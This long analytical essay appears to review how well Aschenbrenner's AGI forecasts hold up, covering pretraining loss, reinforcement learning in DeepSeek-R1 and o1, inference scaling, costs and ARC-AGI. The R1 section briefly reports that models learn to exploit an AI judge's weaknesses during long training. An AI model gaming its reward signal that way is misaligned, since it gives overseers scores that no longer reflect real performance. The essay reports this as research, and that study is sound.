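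Aschenbrenner saw a shortage of data as the main threat to his forecast. Developers had already used much of the internet to train their models. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. He wrote that the shortage could stall progress, but guessed that the companies would overcome it.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

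In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that test the argument more directly, because they measure the models themselves and not what went into them. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. This stage is pretraining, and the usual measure of its success is loss, or log-perplexity, on text that the model has not seen:

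Loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A lower loss is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%.

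After GPT-4, the curve went almost flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that pretraining had changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from its work after pretraining. If effective compute had risen about 600-fold by then, as the trend predicted, one would expect loss to have fallen clearly.

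In early 2026 the loss began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

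One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Brockman had described the company's new base model of about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

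The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact of OpenAI changing how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a broader worry that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The sample of code is small and comes from one company.

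### Unhobbling

If pretraining changed so little before 2026, most of the progress that the 2025/26 forecast depended on had to come from unhobbling. Aschenbrenner's examples include human feedback, which teaches a model to answer questions instead of just continuing text, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets it to work through a problem step by step. He estimated that chain of thought could be equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics. Unhobbling also includes tools and better harnesses. GPT-4's base model scored 5% on METR's agent tasks, the released version 20%, and a version with better training, tools and harness nearly 40%.

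Aschenbrenner did not give unhobbling a growth rate, and said only that its gains were roughly as large as those from the other two drivers. The June 2025 auditor assigned it a rate of half an order of magnitude a year, then found a gain of 0.56, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9. This is a weak test because the conversion from benchmark scores to computation was a rough judgement and the range is wide enough to fit most outcomes.

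Models with nearly the same loss but different later training make a better comparison. The figures below come from IT之家's account of an article by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. The index is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
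| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than either model but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a forecast based on pretraining alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

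Epoch AI also found that capabilities began to improve faster around when reasoning models appeared. It could not isolate the cause, because developers increased reinforcement learning, inference compute and reasoning tokens within the same few months. One of its four measures showed no speed-up. That measure was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such tasks. Gains from unhobbling may therefore be largest on the kinds of tasks companies train for, which would make them a poor guide to general reasoning.

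### Tokens as working time

Aschenbrenner's most prescient argument was about reasoning tokens. He wrote in mid-2024 that a model could use only hundreds of tokens coherently on a problem before it lost track or got stuck. Learning to use millions would be like a person having months to work on a problem instead of a few minutes. He thought a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct its own mistakes.

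For his conversion, he assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The last column uses that rate to convert the smallest number in each row.

| Tokens | Aschenbrenner's equivalent | Extra inference compute | Time for the smallest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (ChatGPT in 2024) | 1 minute |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times | 10 minutes |
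| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Millions | Multiple months | 10,000 times | About 4 weeks |

The arithmetic holds if each row of the table stands for roughly two or three times its smallest number. The rate of 100 tokens a minute is a guess. A hundred tokens are about 75 words, and much of what people do at work, such as studying a diagram or waiting for an experiment to finish, isn't done in words.

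The analogy also assumes that late tokens are as useful as early ones, which depends on how well the model catches its errors. Suppose a model takes one step per thousand tokens, gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake. It has a 37% chance of finishing 100,000 tokens without an error, and a 0.004% chance of finishing a million. A model that catches most of its errors can do far better, which is why Aschenbrenner puts so much weight on error correction. He also assumes that the worker lacks time, not knowledge or talent. A smart high-school student with three more months could write a much better essay, but probably not a publishable proof.

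As evidence that extra thinking can replace extra training, Aschenbrenner cites a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which increasing computation during play by about 1.2 orders of magnitude improved a program as much as increasing training computation by one order. If the same ratio held for language models, letting them think for millions of tokens instead of hundreds would be worth about three orders of magnitude of training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can tell whether a line of play works, while an engineer's project or a lawyer's brief has no comparable test.

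In September 2024, a little over three months later, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Models now write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on hard problems, which is two rows further down the table. At Aschenbrenner's rate, 20,000 tokens equal 3 hours and 20 minutes of thought. That figure measures only effort, since a model can spend 20,000 tokens on something a person would settle in five minutes. METR's time horizons avoid this problem because they are based on how long a task takes a skilled person.

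### From effective compute to a college graduate

The weakest step in the argument is converting orders of magnitude into school years. Unlike effective compute, the distance from preschooler to high-school student has no units, and nobody has shown that it equals the distance from high-school student to researcher. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "highly imperfect". It rests on three models, and he placed GPT-4 at the high-school level largely because of its exam results. Exam results are a fair sign of general ability in a person, because a teenager who does well in exams can also remember last week and learn a new job. GPT-4 did well in exams but lacked those other abilities, and it scored only 27% on the broader test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

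Aschenbrenner replies that the missing abilities hobble the models and that developers will add them. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and knows nothing about the company, and suggested that a model could catch up by reading the company's documents and messages in a very long prompt. More than a year later, well into the period of his forecast, GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories.

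"Situational Awareness" forecast that models would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. If this refers to tasks with clear instructions, the forecast is modest, and it came true by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Models did not yet outpace graduates at a whole job.

Another reviewer marked the forecast "on track" in a scorecard published in June 2026, citing scores of about 83% for GPT-5.4 on GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks, and about 80% for Claude Fable 5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. However, the reviewer described the models as outpacing graduates "across knowledge work". Aschenbrenner did not use that phrase, and two benchmarks of well-specified tasks cannot establish so broad a claim.

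This scorecard and the March 2026 review are not fully independent checks. The March reviewer had Claude carry out the analysis and Gemini criticise it, and the June reviewer used Claude for much of the research and drafting. The June verdict that effective compute was "on track" rests on the 2025 audit and includes no new measurements. The June reviewer marked only one of eight predictions clearly wrong. This was the prediction that freely downloadable models would fade, and the reviewer's reason was that the best of them were three to six months behind the leading models. A reader objected that the most capable models were still proprietary. The reviewer conceded that the margin was not huge but kept the grade.

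### An AI researcher by 2027

The June scorecard left open the forecast of AGI by 2027, which still has a year to run as of December 2026. One test of the forecast is whether AI can improve AI training. In July 2026, METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Each model could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found further improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found none, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, though METR considers that figure very uncertain.

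The gains are small, but the models started from a version that people had already improved 78 times. The contest also differs from research at a leading company. METR (2026) cautioned that agents might solve many textbook problems in AI training but still fail to improve the highly optimised methods that such companies use.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that by November, METR had evidence from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This is the best support so far for Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast, but it is well short of what he described. If AI had taken over part of the research and did that part instantly, a doubling of speed would mean it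 had taken over half of the research, whereas he predicted a system that does all of it.

People disagree about how quickly the other half will follow. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much slower progress on real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. Naam's data are closer than benchmarks are to the job Aschenbrenner had in mind, because a researcher's tasks are messy and can seldom be checked automatically. METR's estimate covers the pace of research as a whole, which can double even if AI is still unreliable at many individual tasks.

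## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: how reasoning tokens raise accuracy

OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, but it solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, attributes the difference to reinforcement learning but gives few details of the method. DeepSeek published many more details when it released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, so R1 is more useful for understanding how such training works.

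### Why it helps to write out the working

A language model produces one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model R1 builds on has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 74 billion arithmetic operations. The computation per token grows somewhat as the text gets longer, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones, but it does not depend on how hard the question is.

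If a model is asked for 47 × 36 and can write only the answer, it has to do the whole multiplication within the computation for one or two tokens. If it can write its working, it can go in small steps, calculating 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then adding the two to get 1,692. Each result stays in the text, where the model can use it for later tokens.

R1 does about 74 billion steps of arithmetic for a single token, so ten thousand tokens of working give it about 740 trillion. The extra tokens also let it do more steps in sequence. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation in which each stage needs the result of the one before may have too many stages to fit within one token. If the calculation is spread over many tokens, it can have as many stages as the length of the text allows. A model that writes out its working can also notice a mistake and try something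 else, although a mistake it misses affects everything that follows.

Extra reasoning tokens help much less on questions that depend on knowing a fact. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, o1 scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-4o in physics and 25 points higher in chemistry, but only 8 points higher in biology. OpenAI did not explain the difference. A likely reason is that physics problems often need a chain of calculations, while biology questions more often test recall.

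Chain-of-thought prompting already gave models some of this benefit. But a model trained only on human writing has seen few complete examples of reasoning because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the solutions people write often leave out reflection and checking. The model learns to produce tidy solutions but gets little practice at recovering from mistakes.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but did not tell it how to reason.

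At each step of training, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The attempts differed because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. A program then gave each attempt a reward based on simple rules. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it ran the code on a set of tests. The model also received a reward for using the markers correctly, but none for length, style or sound intermediate steps. Guo and colleagues chose not to use another AI model as the judge because they had found that a model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses in long training runs.

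The program then compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question:

Advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes every token in the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely, with limits on how far one update can change the model. The signal is crude because a correct attempt may include a pointless detour, which the update also reinforces. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and over that many attempts, habits that help more often than they hurt tend to become more common.

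Reinforcement learning is slow for the amount of computation it uses. The model gets a single score for an attempt thousands of tokens long, whereas in pretraining it is corrected at every token. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

The model also learns nothing about correctness from a question that it always gets wrong, because all 16 attempts earn the same reward and so have an advantage of zero. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 56% if the model succeeds 5% of the time, but under 2% if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on this problem, notes that successes are especially rare in fields that the model has hardly seen. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore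 works best on problems that a model can already solve occasionally.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. They probably grew because attempts with more checking were right more often, so the training updates favoured them. At one point the model suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which suggests that the old limit had been cutting some attempts short.

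R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained a model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and later added training on writing and other general tasks. It published scores for each stage, which help separate the stages' effects. Aider-Polyglot is a programming benchmark, and AlpacaEval 2.0 compares models' answers to general requests.

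| Benchmark | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 6.7% | 25.6% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the mathematics and programming scores a great deal but the score on general requests only a little, with most of that score's improvement coming from later training stages. R1 was not much better than its non-reasoning predecessor at software engineering, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, where checking a change to a large program takes a long time.

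Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass humans on any task with a reliable checker, but they consider tasks without one, such as writing, an open problem. Fast progress on questions with checkable answers was therefore much weaker evidence about the expert reading of AGI than about the task reading.

### What o1's curves showed

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME. One showed accuracy rising with the computation OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with inference compute. Both used a logarithmic scale for computation, and on both the points were close to a straight line. Each tenfold increase therefore added about the same number of percentage points:

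Accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

Here *a* is the accuracy at one unit of compute and *b* is the points gained from each tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each chart covered about a 100-fold range. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, a little over half as much. Ord found a similar slope for inference compute with Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of the AIME, and with several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1.

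Small differences in slope greatly change how much compute is needed to raise accuracy. The table shows the increase needed to go from 40% to 80%.

| Points per tenfold increase | Compute needed for 40 more points |
|---|---|
| 30 | 22 times as much |
| 15 | 460 times as much |
| 10 | 10,000 times as much |
| 5 | 100 million times as much |

If a model scores 40% using 20,000 tokens per question and gains 10 points each time the tokens increase tenfold, it needs 200 million tokens per question to score 80%. At $40 per million output tokens, the price in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the cost of a question rises from 80 cents to $8,000.

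The line also has to bend eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ord interprets the straight part as the middle of an S-shaped curve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens. In September 2024, the charts gave good reason to expect that more spending would soon buy higher scores, and it did when OpenAI ran o3 on ARC-AGI at great expense. But the charts covered only one mathematics exam, and o1's scores were modest when ARC Prize ran the model on its abstract puzzles.

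### Longer chains and more attempts

A developer can spend inference compute on a longer chain of reasoning or on many separate attempts. Early in 2025, researchers from Stanford University, the University of Washington and two other organisations tested longer chains. They trained a medium-sized model, s1-32B, on just 1,000 examples of reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software removed the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". The model then carried on and sometimes found a mistake. This raised its accuracy on the AIME from 50% to 57%. The gains levelled off after several repetitions, and too many could send the model into a loop.

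With separate attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* is correct depends on *p*, the chance that any one is:

Chance of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts include a correct answer 40% of the time and 50 attempts 92% of the time. A benchmark's total score rises more slowly because it contains some problems that the model almost never solves. Bradley Brown and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper on repeated sampling. With one attempt at each problem, an open model fixed 15.9% of the software faults in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% of them at least once.

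A correct answer among 50 is useful only to someone who can pick it out. For a programming problem, good tests may do this automatically. METR (2026) describes the cost of success in such cases as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 5% of the time, a correct answer costs $2 on average, assuming checking is free and never wrong.

OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, show how much checking a model's answers can raise its score. A version of o1 with extra training in programming wrote many solutions to each problem and could submit 50 of them. It scored 156 points on average when OpenAI picked the 50 at random, and 213 when OpenAI picked them using tests and a learned scoring function. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points, enough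 for a gold medal, without any selection by OpenAI. The contest's marking system checked the programs in that trial, but an engineer who has to find one correct program among 10,000 usually has no such system.

If there is no checker, the simplest way to choose among a model's attempts is to take the most common answer. If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 3% of the time, the correct answer will win the vote with enough attempts. But if one wrong answer turns up 20% of the time, more attempts only make that answer more certain to win. Voting helped more when the model was already usually right. On the AIME, going from a single attempt to a vote of 64 raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, but GPT-4o's only from 9% to 13%.

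OpenAI raised o1's score further, from 74% to 93%, by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. That is only about 6 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, compared with Ord's figure of 30 for longer chains. Part of the difference arises because o1 had less room to improve when starting from 74%. According to Brown and colleagues, methods that choose answers by voting or learned scores stop improving after several hundred attempts, even though the chance that at least one attempt is correct keeps rising.

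The best use of extra compute also depends on how hard the problem is. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared repeated attempts, guided by a model that scored each step, with successive revisions of a single answer. Revisions worked best on easier mathematics problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, matching the method to the problem's difficulty let it beat a model 14 times its size. Extra inference compute did little for the hardest problems, where a larger model was a better use of compute.

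### How scores vary with the token budget in 2026

Inference compute now affects test scores enough to distort comparisons between models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. The study allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budget, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. It also used the institute's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

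Some scores, including those on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, kept rising as token budgets grew well beyond the usual size, while others gained less. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably, and less because they used fewer tokens. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate progress between generations.

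Telling the model whether each answer was correct raised scores considerably on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. That makes a high score harder to interpret, because someone asking a new question usually can't tell the model when it is right. Separate attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model works with files and programs that change as it goes. A published score of 60% could come from one try with 64,000 tokens or from repeated tries with 5 million, and only the first would closely resemble a person sitting an exam.

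### Whether training adds new abilities

The strongest challenge to R1's results came in April 2025, when Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of solutions they tried.

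DeepSeek's account is partly consistent with this. Guo and colleagues wrote that their base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out and improve.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a correct answer isn't proof of correct reasoning. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They used another AI model to check the working, and counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead however many attempts they made. But lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues had read the working for some of the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to most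 of them.

*ProRL* offered another reply. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for far longer than usual, on logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model had failed in every attempt. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly argues that no amount of inference compute would have let earlier models complete many of the tasks that METR uses.

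The original finding may well hold for short training on familiar mathematics problems, but it is a poor guide to the limits of what training can achieve in general. It also doesn't make the gains less useful. R1-Zero answered AIME problems correctly at the first attempt about five times as often as its base model. A model that is usually right is far more useful to someone who can't recognise the right answer than one that is right once in 200 attempts.

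### Long puzzles and distracting details

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models and ordinary models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

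Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the failures came from the test. A tower of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a solution for 15 discs lists 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution at all. When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the 15-disc tower, instead of a list of moves, the models did well.

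His objections don't explain every failure. The models still failed on a ten-disc tower, which takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, well within the limit of 64,000. Small errors could explain much of this. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving a three-disc tower, a 36% chance with ten discs and practically no chance with 15. A person working without notes would probably make mistakes too. The test exposed a real weakness in carrying out long mechanical procedures, but a model that can write and run a program can easily avoid it.

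Later results are also evidence against any fixed limit on how long a useful argument can be. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. As OpenAI (2026) pointed out, such a long argument works only if the reasoning is coherent throughout. OpenAI then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute.

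Longer reasoning sometimes makes an answer worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, gives examples. One group of questions mentions two pieces of fruit, adds an irrelevant probability and asks how many pieces there are. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more often the irrelevant number distracted them. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring such details, but tended to apply the solution to a famous problem to questions that only resembled it. When predicting students' grades, some models that reasoned for longer gave less weight to hours of study, a sensible predictor, and more to details that had little to do with grades. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

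Gema and colleagues designed their questions to expose the problem, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. But the problem also appears outside trick questions. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. Their results still improved with budgets of millions of tokens spread over many calls, so more total reasoning can still help when each call is capped. DeepSeek also found that R1 sometimes wrote far too much in reply to simple questions. These findings are a good reason to match the amount of reasoning to the task, but the gains on hard problems with checkable answers are still large.

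### The cost of reasoning and how fast it falls

Ord's main objection is economic. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the ordinary model it was probably built from. At the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens productively. He estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but a company pays for 30 times as many tokens every time someone uses the model at that level.

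He also argued that reinforcement learning would soon become expensive. When it was a tiny part of training, a company could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. By July 2025, xAI was apparently using as much computation on it for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, so he concluded that most further gains would have to come from ever longer reasoning.

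Epoch AI accepted that reinforcement learning improves results largely by making chains of thought longer, but disputed both of Ord's conclusions about cost. His comparison of slopes rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis, and better training methods can make the curve steeper. The cost of a given result also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Because its tokens were more expensive, the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months.

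Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and “larger tasks use more compute”* adds that the cost of running a model can rise without diminishing returns, because larger tasks take more compute. A month-long project takes more tokens than an hour-long one, just as it takes more of a person's time. On this view, inference scaling makes AI less competitive only if the AI's cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood Research found that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every three months, even when it excluded models that cost more than a small share of the human price. One weakness of the analysis is that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

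In February 2026, Ord said in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year". Progress sped up instead, according to OpenAI's loss figures and METR's estimate for Anthropic. Some of the new gains came from pretraining, which Ord had described as stalled, so he may still have been right about the returns to reinforcement learning, but his forecast shows the risk of predicting total progress from the limits of one method.

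The price of a given score has fallen even faster than Epoch AI estimated in that reply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25%. The two figures agree if the lower one corrects for guessing on four-option questions.

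Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that prices fall five-fold to ten-fold a year. The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Competition may explain part of this, since a company can charge a premium until its rivals catch up.

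The decline continued in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports their results on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with each model at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Released | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57 | $6.24 |
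| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 57 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 62 | $4.00 |

Sol matched a model that was less than three months old for about a sixth of the cost. Some of the savings came from shorter output. On OpenAI's own test of long office projects, the new Astra scored 6.2 points higher than the old one while using 22% fewer output tokens.

OpenAI also advertised that the new Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at one called "xhigh". Fable's score also left out nine of the 122 tasks. The last few points of accuracy can cost many times as much as those before them, so the cost ratio partly reflects the choice of setting.

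Falling prices can offset the rising cost of moving up a logarithmic curve, but how quickly depends on the slope. If prices fall 13-fold a year, they cancel a 22-fold increase in cost in a little over a year and a 10,000-fold increase in about three and a half years. In practice it would take longer, because the price of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the score gets older. Companies are also adding hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. On its own, that would add about 7 points to a score that rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute.

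Benchmark prices probably overstate how fast real work is getting cheaper. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be less dependable elsewhere. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that the price of open-ended work also includes failed attempts, checks and paying the person who approves the result. If an AI's answer costs $1 and a person paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes to check it, the total is $11. If the answer becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls to about $10.08.

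## OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI tests

Of the benchmark results available at the start of 2025, people most often cited o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 as evidence that general reasoning was close. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows.

### What the puzzles measure

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. Suppose the first pair has a blue ring in the middle of a black grid, and the space inside the ring turns yellow. The rule might be to put yellow in the centre of the grid, or inside anything blue. The second pair has two red rings near the edges, and both fill with yellow, which rules out both ideas. In the third pair, a green ring with a gap in its side stays empty, so the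 rule must be to fill only closed shapes. The solver then gets a new grid with six shapes, some closed and some open, and has to draw the result. An answer counts only if every square is right, and the solver gets two tries.

Chollet explained this design in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can make a machine good at almost any fixed task by giving it enough practice or building in enough human knowledge. A chess program can beat the world champion and still be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. His puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count, and their rules vary so much that memorising old puzzles should help little with new ones.

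ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had learned every profession during training might meet the expert reading of AGI but not this definition, if it needed thousands of examples to learn anything else.

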